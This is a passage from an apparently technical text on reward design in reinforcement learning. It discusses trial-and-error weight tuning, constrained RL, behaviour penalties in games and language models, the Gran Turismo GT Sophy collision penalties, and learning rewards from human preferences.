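Most designers instead try some weights, watch the trained agent and try others. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way. The team then watched 30 people design a reward by trial and error. The participants, from four American research universities, were 17 PhD students, 12 master's students or advanced undergraduates, and one postdoctoral researcher. All had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research.

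Their task was a version of the food-and-water grid from the first section, and the true score was again the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry. Each episode lasted 200 steps. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They knew that the designers of the ten best agents would get a $10 bonus.

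Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water, usually because they ranked the four combinations of hunger and thirst from worst to best and gave each a number to match. One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for neither. Under this reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and keep drinking, collecting 0.3 again and again. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up over time.

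Booth and colleagues also found that participants *overfitted* their rewards, tuning them to one algorithm or group of settings at the expense of others. To test this, they trained three standard algorithms on every reward each participant had tried. They counted a participant's final choice as overfitted if one of that participant's earlier rewards beat it by a wide margin on any of the three. Of the 22 participants whose results allowed the test, 15 had overfitted. One had tried a reward that scored 138,092 over 5,000 training episodes with an algorithm called DDQN, then submitted another that scored 1,031.

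The test is rather easy to fail. Participants tried about four rewards each, so a typical final choice faced about nine comparisons and failed if it lost one of them badly. The separate computer experiments are stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues trained one algorithm on 5,196 reward functions under different discount factors and learning rates, and ranked the rewards in each setting by the agents' true scores. The rankings from different settings agreed only weakly, scoring between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings.

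Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. In the first ten training runs, one reward averaged 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with another algorithm, A2C. When the team repeated the test 30 times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, a smaller but still very large gap.

These results come from one small grid world, and a real project would last longer than an hour, but they are still a warning about behaviour weights. A designer who raises λ until the twitching stops has found a weight that works with one algorithm, one discount factor and one length of training. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the real goal and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn. In the room search, the officers' specification can be the first definition. The designer can then adjust λ freely, as long as they use the specification to choose which policy to keep.

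### Limits and floors

Some standards cannot be expressed as a fixed weight. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway to their destination with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. A reward proportional to progress gives both services the same average score, though few passengers would consider them equally good.

The designer can instead set a limit on one quantity and let training find the best value of the other. With $J_{\text{task}}$ for average task reward and $J_{\text{odd}}$ for the average amount of unwanted behaviour, the options are:

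$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Weighted sum:}\quad & \max\; J_{\text{task}} - \lambda J_{\text{odd}} \\
\text{Behaviour limit:}\quad & \max\; J_{\text{task}} \;\text{ subject to }\; J_{\text{odd}} \le d \\
\text{Performance floor:}\quad & \min\; J_{\text{odd}} \;\text{ subject to }\; J_{\text{task}} \ge V
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the agent in the larger building could learn any of four policies. The last column gives the weights at which each would have the highest weighted sum, with a bonus of 10 and a penalty of 4λ per reversal.

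| Policy | Success | Reversals per search | Favoured when λ is |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Twitching | 97% | 100 | below 0.00028 |
| Steady | 96% | 10 | 0.00028 to 0.016 |
| Very still | 91% | 2 | 0.016 to 1.14 |
| Frozen | 0% | 0 | above 1.14 |

A limit of ten reversals selects the steady policy, and a floor of 90% success selects the very still one. The designer needs no weight in either case, but has to know which quantity to fix. The agent gains nothing by going below ten reversals under the limit, whereas under the floor it gives up five percentage points of success to remove eight reversals that nobody had complained about. A limit suits the room search better, because the officers' recordings show how many reversals are normal.

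In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) at the games company Ubisoft tested how hard it is to find good weights by searching. They trained an agent to reach a goal in an arena while keeping a marker in view 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. For each requirement, they tried seven penalty weights, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward.

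With the marker alone, all seven weights produced agents that met the requirement, and many of these agents also performed well. With the marker and the lava, two of 49 combinations produced an agent that met both requirements and did the task well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did.

Roy and colleagues then let training set the weights. For each requirement they defined a cost of 1 on every step that breaks it and 0 on every other step. The average cost is then simply the share of steps on which the agent misbehaves, so a designer can write "at most 1% of steps on lava" without knowing anything about reward scales. Training adjusts the policy and the weights together to solve

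$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_{\text{task}}(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k\big(J_k(\pi) - d_k\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $J_k$ is the rate of misbehaviour $k$ and $d_k$ is its limit. While the agent exceeds a limit, the corresponding weight $\lambda_k$ goes up. Once the agent is within the limit, the weight comes down again. At any one moment the agent is still maximising a weighted sum, but the designer no longer has to guess the weights.

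This method can fail too. When Roy and colleagues set an impossible limit, that the agent must never touch the ground, the weight on that limit kept growing until learning collapsed. They fixed this by making all the weights, including the main task's, add up to 1. Imposing five requirements at once caused a harder problem. The agent satisfied all five but never learned to reach the goal, like the frozen policy in the table. They solved this by adding a requirement that the agent succeed in at least 99% of episodes. The agent learned even faster when the weight on that requirement could also strengthen the ordinary reward for approaching the goal.

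The comparison with the weight search is not quite fair, because the agents with five requirements trained for ten million steps, while each run in the search lasted only three million. A better search might also have found something between the seven values. But 343 runs are far more than most designers can carry out, and the method also worked with four requirements in a larger world with hills and buildings, after up to 50 million steps.

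A limit on an average still allows bad episodes. An agent that reverses its camera 100 times in one search out of ten, and never in the other nine, averages ten reversals per search. If the officers would reject that one search, the designer should count the searches that exceed the limit instead of averaging the reversals.

### ABC-RL: reducing odd behaviour above a performance floor

*Towards Human-Like RL* takes the reverse approach and sets a minimum level of performance. Its method, Adaptive Behavioral Costs in Reinforcement Learning (ABC-RL), aims to reduce shaking and spinning. The researchers set the minimum on performance because designers rarely know in advance how much of this movement a game requires. In one of their test games, an agent has to shake a little to collect objects efficiently, and too strict a limit on shaking could stop it from learning.

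The first step is to measure the behaviour. For shaking, a program looks at the last eight horizontal actions and counts how often the agent switches between left and right, ignoring any pauses in between. It divides the count by seven, the highest number possible, so strict alternation costs 1 and three switches cost 3/7. The spinning cost is 1 each time the agent turns all the way round to face its original direction. The total cost at step $t$ is

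$$C_t = C_{\text{shake},t} + \alpha\,C_{\text{spin},t}$$

The researchers set $\alpha$ to 1 for simplicity, which is itself an exchange rate between the two habits.

Next, the designer finds the best score an agent reaches with no behaviour costs, and sets the floor $V_{\text{th}}$ at 80% of it. During training, ABC-RL subtracts the cost from the game's reward with a weight that depends on recent performance:

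$$r'_t = r_t - \Lambda C_t, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{W}{1 + e^{-(V_{\text{avg}} - V_{\text{th}})/h}}$$

$V_{\text{avg}}$ is the average score over the last ten episodes, $W$ is the largest weight allowed, and $h$ sets how gradually the weight rises. This S-shaped curve is a *sigmoid*. Suppose the best unconstrained score is 50, so the floor is 40, and that $W$ is 1 and $h$ is 2. An agent that averages 30 has a weight of about 0.007, so it can learn the game with almost no penalty for shaking. At 40 the weight is 0.5, and at 50 it is 0.99.

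The sigmoid approximates a weight that the researchers derived from the constrained problem. They also tested a version, AB-CPO, that uses the derived weight directly but needs a way to judge when the policy has become stable. The sigmoid is simpler, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent stays above the floor, and the designer still has to choose $W$ and $h$.

The first test was Banana Collector, a game in which the agent gains a point for each yellow banana and loses one for each blue banana. The researchers trained four kinds of agent, with three runs of a million steps each. The agent without behaviour costs scored highest but shook and spun a great deal. ABC-RL and AB-CPO scored slightly lower but shook far less and hardly spun.

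An agent with a constant weight of 1 clearly scored worst. It almost stopped shaking, but by the end of training it spun about as much as the agent with no costs. The researchers think the shaking cost dominated its reward, so it learned to avoid shaking and neglected everything else.

For comparison, eight people played 80 games in total, and all four kinds of agent outscored them. Like the people, ABC-RL and AB-CPO hardly ever spun. AB-CPO also shook about as much as the people did, while ABC-RL shook more than AB-CPO. Nobody judged whether the agents looked human, so the experiment shows a match only on the two measured habits, spinning and shaking.

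The researchers then tried four games from DMLab-30, a collection of three-dimensional game worlds. ABC-RL scored close to the unconstrained agent in a game of collecting objects and in a puzzle with keys and doors, with almost no shaking or spinning. The constant weight also worked in a game of laser tag, where scores rose steadily and shaking and spinning nearly disappeared.

The fourth game, a water maze, exposed a weakness. The agent has to turn and look around to find a hidden platform, but the weight on the costs of shaking and spinning rose with its score. When the weight rose, the agent turned less, stopped finding the platform and lost points, so its score went up and down during training. It did better than the agent with the constant weight but worse than the one with no costs.

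An adaptive weight cannot correct a penalty that applies to the wrong movement. In the room search, the spinning penalty would apply to the full look round that the officers' specification allows. Before adjusting any weight, the designer should check which movements the term penalises in recordings of people doing the same task.

### Readable reasoning in a language model

The same trade-off arises in training language models. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described R1-Zero, a model that learned to solve problems by writing out its reasoning. Its reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and the response had the right format. R1-Zero became good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

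For the next model, R1, the company added a behaviour term called the language-consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

DeepSeek-AI added the share of target-language words directly to the rest of the reward. If a correct answer earns 1, raising that share from 80% to 95% adds as much reward as a gain of 15 percentage points in accuracy.

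The training algorithm makes the real price less predictable. It is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and it samples 16 responses to each question and scores each one against the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose all 16 answers are correct, but half of the responses score 1.0 for language and the other half 0.9. Dividing by the small standard deviation gives them scores of +1 and −1. If the language scores were identical but half the answers were right and half wrong, the responses would get the same +1 and −1. So on questions the model always gets right, a slight difference in language affects the policy as much as the difference between right and wrong does on other questions.

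DeepSeek-AI tested the term on a smaller model with seven billion parameters. The reward kept the model's language consistency stable during training, whereas it declined steadily without the reward. The model trained with the reward performed comparably in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. The company accepted this slight loss because people prefer reasoning they can read, although the test measured language consistency rather than how well readers followed the reasoning.

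The scores of successive versions of R1 are not a reliable measure of how much performance is lost by rewarding human-like behaviour. Accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 77.9% for R1-Zero to 59.0% for the next version, but *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the drop to the small set of example solutions used at that stage.

Later work suggests that the loss in performance depends on the language. *Think Natively* (2025) reports that removing its language reward made a small model more accurate, but the model then answered every question in English. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, trained nine models and compared a reward for reasoning in English with a reward for reasoning in the language of the question. On the languages used in training, models given the English reward scored 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points higher, depending on the model. The gap was much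 larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French or German. Both groups of models had a language reward, so these figures measure the effect of choosing one language over another, not the effect of having a language reward.

Dobler and colleagues also changed how the terms combine. Their models received the language reward, worth up to half as much as a correct answer, only when the answer was correct. A wrong answer in the right language earned nothing, so every correct answer scored higher than every wrong one. The team had seen training collapse in early experiments with less widely used languages, and this arrangement avoided it. In the room search, a steady-camera bonus given only after the agent finds the keys would work the same way, because an agent that froze would never collect it.

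## Turning professional criticism into reward terms: the Gran Turismo case

Well-chosen weights help little if the reward penalises the wrong behaviour, and in many fields only professionals can say which behaviour to penalise. Sony AI, a research laboratory that Sony launched in 2020, faced this problem with GT Sophy, an agent that races cars in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo. During 2021, expert drivers and race officials criticised successive versions of the agent, and the team revised the reward and the training in response.

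Driving fast on an empty track was the easier part. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) reports that in July 2021 three of the world's top players each tried to beat the agent's lap time on a different track, and lost by 0.2 to 1.8 seconds.

Races against other drivers also involve *stewards*, human judges who review incidents and decide which drivers to penalise. A penalised car must slow to 100 km/h in certain zones until it has served its penalty. Stewards tolerate a little accidental contact, but the rules are ambiguous, and a decision may depend on how a bump affected the cars. The agent could tell from the game's data when two cars touched, but not whether anyone deserved a penalty.

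### The eight reward terms

Wurman and colleagues' published reward is a weighted sum of eight terms. They tuned the weights by hand for each of three tracks. The table gives each term before weighting, for one 0.1-second step. Here $v$ is the car's speed, $\Delta t$ is the time spent off course or touching a wall since the last step, and $\Delta\mathbf{v}$ is the difference in velocity between two colliding cars.

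| Term | Form | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Course progress | Metres gained along the centre line; zero while off course | Fast laps |
| Off-course penalty | $-\Delta t_{\text{off}}\,v^2$ | No cutting of corners |
| Wall penalty | $-\Delta t_{\text{wall}}\,v^2$ | No contact with walls |
| Tyre-slip penalty | Minus the amount of slip times its angle, added over four tyres | Control of the car |
| Passing bonus | Metres gained on each nearby opponent; negative if lost | Overtaking and defending |
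| Any-collision penalty | −1 for contact with any car | No pushing |
| Rear-end penalty | $-\lVert\Delta\mathbf{v}\rVert^2$ for hitting a car in front | No fast bumps from behind |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | −1 for contact that was probably the agent's fault | Extra charge for clear offences |

The team applied the unsporting-collision penalty only on the Circuit de la Sarthe, the fastest track. It also dropped the tyre-slip penalty there and made the off-course penalty proportional to speed instead of speed squared, because the squared values became too large.

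Early agents, rewarded for progress alone, learned to follow a fast opponent and collect reward without risking a crash. The passing bonus corrected this. It covers cars up to 40 metres ahead and 20 metres behind, so an agent that moves from 40 metres behind a car to 20 metres ahead of it earns about 60 before weighting, and loses the same amount if it falls back again. An agent therefore gains nothing by letting a car past and overtaking it again, unlike the bicycle agent that circled to collect its progress reward.

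The off-course penalty improved speed as well as conduct. When the team removed it from the time-trial agent's reward, the average lap on the Lago Maggiore track slowed from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds. The share of laps that stayed within the course limits fell from 98% to 90%.

### From timid to ruthless

Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the collision penalties changed. In the first tests against some of the best racers at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the game, the reward penalised the agent for every collision, even those the other driver caused. The agent earned more reward by avoiding cars it was entitled to race, so it braked too cautiously near opponents and gave way when they approached. To show the effect more clearly, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over, waited for the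 other cars to pass and then drove round the track alone.

The team next tried to penalise only collisions that the agent caused. They considered training a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to assign blame, but they had too few labelled collisions. Instead, they wrote rules by hand, drawing on those few examples and on conversations with stewards. Every version had a loophole that let the agent hit an opponent without being penalised. According to Wurman and colleagues, attempts to model blame more accurately led to policies that stewards and test drivers judged much too aggressive.

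Just over a week before the July 2021 event, Polyphony Digital's racers tested the latest agents. The agents crashed into opponents to push them out of the way and blocked them too aggressively when they tried to pass. The racers warned that officials would disqualify such agents for poor sportsmanship.

In the week that remained, the team combined a small penalty for any collision with larger ones for rear-ending and, at Sarthe, for unsporting collisions. They defined an unsporting collision as rear-ending or sideswiping a car on a straight, or colliding in a bend unless the opponent had hit the agent from behind.

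An example with invented numbers shows why combining the penalties can work where each kind fails alone. Suppose overtaking a car earns a reward of 3, and a fair attempt carries a 10% risk of contact that is nobody's fault. The agent could also shove the other car aside in a way that the fault rule misses.

| Penalty | Average reward for a fair attempt | Reward for the undetected shove |
|---|---:|---:|
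| 50 for any contact | −2 | −47 |
| 50 for contact at fault | 3 | 3 |
| 5 for any contact, plus 45 at fault | 2.5 | −2 |

The agent never tries to pass under the first reward and can shove other cars without penalty under the second. Combining the two makes a fair attempt worthwhile and shoving a net loss, even though the fault rule is no more accurate. The small penalty only has to exceed what the agent gains from contact that the rule misses.

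Wurman and colleagues later tested the design by removing parts of the collision penalties and retraining. The agents became more aggressive, and the stewards and test drivers rejected them as much too unsportsmanlike. Raising the any-collision penalty at Sarthe had made the agent very timid, so the team added the more selective penalty.

Restoring the penalty for every collision did not make the agent timid again. Sony AI attributes this to better driving and better training opponents. At first, the agent had located other cars with virtual rays, which did not directly measure speed and could miss a car altogether. The final version received the position, velocity and acceleration of each nearby car, so it could drive close to others more safely. An agent that rarely crashes by accident incurs fewer collision penalties when it drives close to other cars, so the early timidity, which had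 looked like the result of a faulty reward, was partly due to a lack of skill.

### The two races of 2021

The July event matched four copies of GT Sophy against four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers. Each of the three races awarded 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points from first place to last, and the final race, at Sarthe, counted double. The human team won 86 to 70, although GT Sophy finished first in two races. GT Sophy's cars received two collision infractions and one warning, and the humans received one infraction.

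In *Sony's racing AI destroyed its human competitors by being nice (and fast)*, Takuma Miyazono, one of the four drivers, recalled afterwards that the agent had pushed drivers off the track by entering corners aggressively. But Michael Spranger of Sony AI told Digital Trends, in *Gran Turismo Sophy devs explain how it taught an AI racer*, that the agent had lost because it was too timid. Both may be right, because an agent can crowd an opponent in one corner and give way needlessly in the next. In that case, raising or lowering a single penalty will fix one fault and worsen the other.

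The rematch came 111 days later, according to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026). In the meantime the team enlarged the network, changed the training scenarios and opponents, and made small changes to the rewards. Top drivers tested the agent every week or two. In October, GT Sophy won 104 to 52 and took the first two places in every race.

Miyazono now found that the agent left just enough space when two cars entered a corner side by side, and said that it felt like racing another person. The penalty counts do not show the same improvement. At Sarthe alone, GT Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. Three races are too few to measure how often an agent commits fouls. So many things changed at once that it is also impossible to tell how much the revised reward contributed.

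Expert opinion also influenced which policy raced. Policies saved at different points in the same training run differed slightly in skill and conduct, although they were trained with the same reward. The team filtered thousands of them by lap times, collisions and tests of particular skills. A committee then reviewed the figures and videos, and test drivers raced against the finalists. A designer can therefore respond to an expert's objection by choosing another saved policy, without changing the reward.

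The start at Sarthe needed its own policy. Eight cars accelerate from a standstill into a chicane, a tight sequence of bends, and the start was far more chaotic with human drivers than with other copies of GT Sophy. The team tried many rewards to find a policy that test drivers accepted for the start and that didn't lose too many places. In October that policy drove the first 2,100 metres, then a slightly more competitive one took over. The leading GT Sophy car still collided with a human driver in the first chicane and dropped to last place before recovering to win.

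### The same reward against different opponents

Training an agent only against copies of itself did not prepare it to race people. A human driver may brake a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would, and an agent that doesn't expect this will hit the car from behind and receive the penalty.

To measure how much training opponents matter, the researchers kept the October reward and varied the opponents. They trained five agents from scratch with each of three groups of opponents, then raced teams of four against the October version of GT Sophy at Sarthe. Each agent's result was an average over ten races of seven laps. A team score of 19.5 would have been a tie. The researchers also counted questionable collisions as a rough guide to likely penalties.

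| Training opponents | Competitiveness | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| The game's built-in drivers | Middling | Many questionable collisions |
| Earlier agents prone to causing accidents | Poor | Kept away from other cars |
| Built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents | Best | Fewest questionable collisions overall |

The built-in drivers behaved too much alike for the agents to learn how to race anyone else. Agents trained against accident-prone opponents learned that being near another car usually led to a collision, so they stayed away. Sony AI compares this to learned helplessness. Since the reward was the same in all three groups, an expert who called the first group reckless and the second timid would have been describing the effect of each group's training opponents. Changing the collision penalty in response would not have addressed the cause.

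### Wheels on the grass

GT Sophy often dropped a wheel onto the grass beside the track and skidded into the corner. Emily Jones, one of the July time-trial drivers, called it "a controlled crash" that she might manage one time in a hundred. The move was legal because the game counted a car as off course only when three or more tyres were out of bounds, and the reward used the same definition.

The stewards' rules and the competition gave the team no reason to forbid this. But before the agent's release to players of Gran Turismo 7 in February 2023, Polyphony Digital wanted it to be a model of good racing style. Peter Wurman, who led the project, told Digital Trends that putting two tyres on the grass was not quite what one could do in a real race car, so the team encouraged the agent to stay between the lines. By 2025, GT Sophy's reward penalised having even one tyre off course, as Ma, Subramanian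 and colleagues (2025) report in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, which describes a system that writes such rewards automatically.

The change left other unusual driving alone. The agent also took corners on lines that professionals had never considered, and Miyazono tried to copy some of them.

The 2025 reward also contains a penalty that tries to determine fault, despite the earlier loopholes. It comes with a constant penalty for any contact, as in the repair of July 2021. Two newer terms discourage sudden changes in steering angle and frequent changes of direction. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) gives a formula for the first:

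$$r_t^s = -|\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}|$$

where $\theta_t$ is the steering angle at step $t$. Because the formula does not square the change, it charges nothing extra for a sudden turn, and the penalty on frequent changes of direction has to do much of the work against twitching.

The right amount of aggression may also depend on who is playing. In *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026) penalised the agent for being inside a zone around each opponent, with two numbers setting the zone's size. They varied these numbers during training and included them in the policy's input, so a user can choose a more or less aggressive driver afterwards without retraining. This suits differences in taste, but it would not excuse ramming, which stewards would penalise whatever the player preferred.

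### From a complaint to a term

The Gran Turismo revisions suggest a procedure for turning a spoken criticism into a reward term. Suppose a police officer is searching a room alongside the key-finding agent and complains, "It keeps cutting me up." The designer first asks the officer to mark each time this happened in the recordings, as well as the close passes that were acceptable. The officer marks 20 bad passes and 30 acceptable ones.

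The designer then looks for an event that a program can detect and that separates the two groups. A first guess might be "the agent crosses within a metre in front of a walking person". On the recordings, this rule catches 17 of the 20 bad passes and wrongly flags four of the 30 acceptable ones. Penalising acceptable passes may make the agent a little timid. The three missed bad passes are more dangerous, because training pushes the policy towards bad behaviour that the rule does not penalise. If the agent walked straight at the officer until the officer stopped in all three, the new agent may do that far more often.

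So the designer adds a small penalty whenever a person near the agent has to stop, whoever is at fault, and a larger one for the crossings that the rule detects. Before training, it is worth writing down the easiest way to gain reward while still annoying the officer, and calculating its reward.

After training, the officers watch the new agent in the same rooms and some new ones. They should look for any fault, not only the one they reported, because a repair can cause the opposite problem. If the agent now stands aside whenever a person enters, the designer should check its training before reducing the penalty. The simulated people may have walked into it so often that standing aside was the best policy.

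Experts are good at pointing to unacceptable moments, comparing two runs and recognising which situations matter. A retired competitive driver helped the GT Sophy team identify a few critical situations on each track, and the team built training scenarios around them. But a steward cannot be expected to supply a formula for fault, let alone its weight relative to a metre of progress. A driver also cannot tell from a video whether an agent rammed another car because of its reward, its training opponents or its view of the other cars.

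Experts also disagree with one another. Ma and colleagues asked ten people familiar with Gran Turismo 7 which of two agents was better at winning races with good sportsmanship, and the judges agreed 78.5% of the time. So a reward that matched all of one judge's choices would still conflict with many of the others'. The designer should have several people judge the same runs and discuss the disagreements before turning a disputed judgment into a penalty.

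### Why feedback depends on the last version

People judge a policy partly by comparing it with what they have just seen. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with online workers who trained a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones, and the workers rated each step from −50 to 50.

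The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds, some workers saw a bad dog walk through the green squares, others saw an alright dog take an unnecessary detour, and the rest saw a good dog take the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour, starting with the same first step. Workers rated that step 9.8 on average after the bad dog, −18.3 after the alright dog and −10.8 after the good one. The difference between the alright and good groups was not statistically significant, but workers clearly rated the later behaviour higher after seeing the bad dog.

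The workers were not professionals, and a grid world is very different from a race, but the same effect could easily mislead a designer. After an afternoon of being rammed, a driver may praise an agent that merely crowds other cars. If the designer turns that praise into a positive reward for crowding, the agent will learn to crowd other cars.

To guard against this, the designer can include the same few reference runs in every session, such as a good human run, one from the previous version and a known bad one, and shuffle the order. Experts can then rank the runs instead of scoring each one, so that they don't judge a run good enough just because it is better than last week's.

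### Checking a reward before training

A set of ranked runs can also expose a bad reward before anyone spends days training an agent on it. Ng's test from the first section asks whether the reward gives a higher score to a human run than to an agent's run. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extend this kind of comparison to many pairs with the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in a run. The coefficient is

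$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the expert rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that tie only for the expert. A coefficient of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means that the reward ranks every pair in the opposite order from the expert.

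Suppose the officers compare five pairs of room searches, drawn from four runs. The steady and twitching runs each take 60 steps, the calm run takes 90, and the motionless run never finds the keys. Only the twitching run contains camera reversals, one on every step after the first. The table shows the returns under three rewards, with the officers' preferred run first.

| Officers' preference | Keys only | 0.02 per reversal | 0.05 per reversal |
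|---|---|---|---|
| Steady over twitching | 5.53, 5.53 | 5.53, 4.64 | 5.53, 3.31 |
| Steady over calm | 5.53, 4.09 | 5.53, 4.09 | 5.53, 4.09 |
| Calm over twitching | 4.09, 5.53 | 4.09, 4.64 | 4.09, 3.31 |
| Calm over motionless | 4.09, 0 | 4.09, 0 | 4.09, 0 |
| Twitching over motionless | 5.53, 0 | 4.64, 0 | 3.31, 0 |
| **Coefficient** | **0.45** | **0.60** | **1.00** |

The keys-only reward agrees with the officers on three pairs, reverses one and ties one, so its coefficient is

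$$\frac{3-1}{\sqrt{(3+1+1)(3+1+0)}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 0.45$$

A penalty of 0.02 breaks the tie, but the reward still ranks the twitching run above the calm one. Any penalty between about 0.033 and 0.12, such as 0.05, makes the reward rank all five pairs as the officers do. Adding pairs that the officers find hard to judge would narrow this range.

The coefficient can only reveal faults that appear in the chosen runs. None of these five pairs includes an agent swaying in a corner to collect a faulty tile bonus, so a reward with that loophole could still score 1. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied set of runs, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. The two runs in each pair should start from the same situation, because correctly applied potential-based shaping then leaves the coefficient unchanged. Even a perfect score doesn't show that an agent can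 learn from the reward.

They tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, using the food-and-water grid from earlier sections. The participants saw 12 runs with a ranking that was presented as an expert's but came from the task's true score. They then chose between pairs of reward functions. When they saw only the reward functions and the ranked runs, 65% of their choices were the function that trained better agents. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95% with an added chart of the rankings. Average workload on a seven-point scale fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient alone. The study did not count the time a real expert would need to rank the runs.

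Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 practitioners to set all eight weights in Lunar Lander's reward. One of the researchers had stood in for the expert by comparing 148 pairs of landings. All the participants could see the return of each run as they changed the weights, but only six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because the groups were so small. Participants changed the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it, so it improved the outcome more than it reduced the work.

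The coefficient may need many more comparisons in a complicated task. Ma and colleagues tested how well it predicted which Gran Turismo agents would be preferred after training, using a language model's preferences in place of an expert's. It needed about 100 preferences to do clearly better than guessing. Their system had collected ten per round over at most four rounds, so they concluded that filtering rewards by the coefficient had probably helped little.

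Muslimani and colleagues also adjusted two of the weights in a Gran Turismo 7 reward to fit preferences for aggressive or timid driving. The default reward weighted overtaking and collisions at 0.5 each. The aggressive version raised the overtaking weight to 2.7 and cut the collision weight almost to zero, while the timid version set overtaking to zero and collisions to 2.4. Compared with the default agents, the timid agents had fewer collisions and finished further back. The aggressive agents collided and left the track more often, but did not finish significantly higher.

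## Learning the wanted behaviour from human preferences and demonstrations

For each behaviour term so far, someone had to notice a bad habit and find a way to measure it. Guo and colleagues object that this takes a great deal of work. The work may never end, because an agent penalised for one odd habit can keep or develop another. The banana-collecting agent, for example, almost stopped shaking but kept spinning. Penalties also cover only the habits that somebody has noticed and can describe, and a robot hand with 24 joints can look wrong in many more ways than a camera that turns left or right.

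The alternative to hand-crafting a reward is to learn the wanted behaviour from people, who can compare the agent's runs or do the task themselves. For language models, experts can also write checklists that a second model applies.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

An officer who can't define a natural search can still watch two clips and pick the more natural one. A *reward model* is a neural network that learns to output rewards consistent with such choices. The usual method relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers clip $A$ to clip $B$:

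$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

$R(A)$ is the sum of the model's rewards over clip $A$. Suppose the reward model gives a steady search a total of 2 and a twitching one a total of 1. The predicted probability that the officer prefers the steady search is then $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 73%. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the officer's choice, which is 0.31 for the steady clip and 1.31 for the twitching one. If the officer picks the twitching clip, training raises its score relative to the steady clip's. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which would lower the 73% to about 71%.

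In 2017, researchers used this method to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright, a movement that is hard to describe in a formula. The training took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the researchers' time. People compared new clips of one to two seconds while the policy trained on the current reward model, and the reward model learned from their answers.

Human comparisons also improved on a hand-written reward term. The standard reward for a four-legged robot already included a bonus for staying upright, but the robot learned much better from people asked to prefer clips in which it stood upright than from simulated choices based on that reward.

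### Penalties and preferences on a robot hand

*Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares a learned reward with hand-written penalties, using simulated robot hands that throw objects, open doors and twist bottle caps. Five people watched pairs of videos and chose the more human-like one, or said they were not sure. They made 1,000 comparisons in each of four rounds, and the team retrained the reward model and the policies after each round.

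The reward model received only the hand's joint positions and commands over about a third of a second. Because it had no information about the object, one model could serve every task. The team added its output $r_{\text{HF}}$ to the task reward:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, c\, r_{\text{HF}}$$

Here $c$ is the average size of the task reward, so the learned term keeps roughly the same relative weight as the agent improves. Since $r_{\text{HF}}$ lies between −1 and 1, setting $\alpha$ to 0.2, as the team did in one experiment, means the learned term can add or subtract at most a fifth of $c$.

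For comparison, the researchers trained other policies with penalties on torque and energy use. The table gives success rates on the four tasks where they tried both methods.

| Task | Original reward | With penalties | With learned reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Throw and catch | 74% | 63% | 62% |
| Hand over an object | 83% | 78% | 79% |
| Twist off a bottle cap | 63% | 0% | 58% |
| Take the cap off a pen | 66% | 38% | 78% |
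| **Average** | **71%** | **45%** | **69%** |

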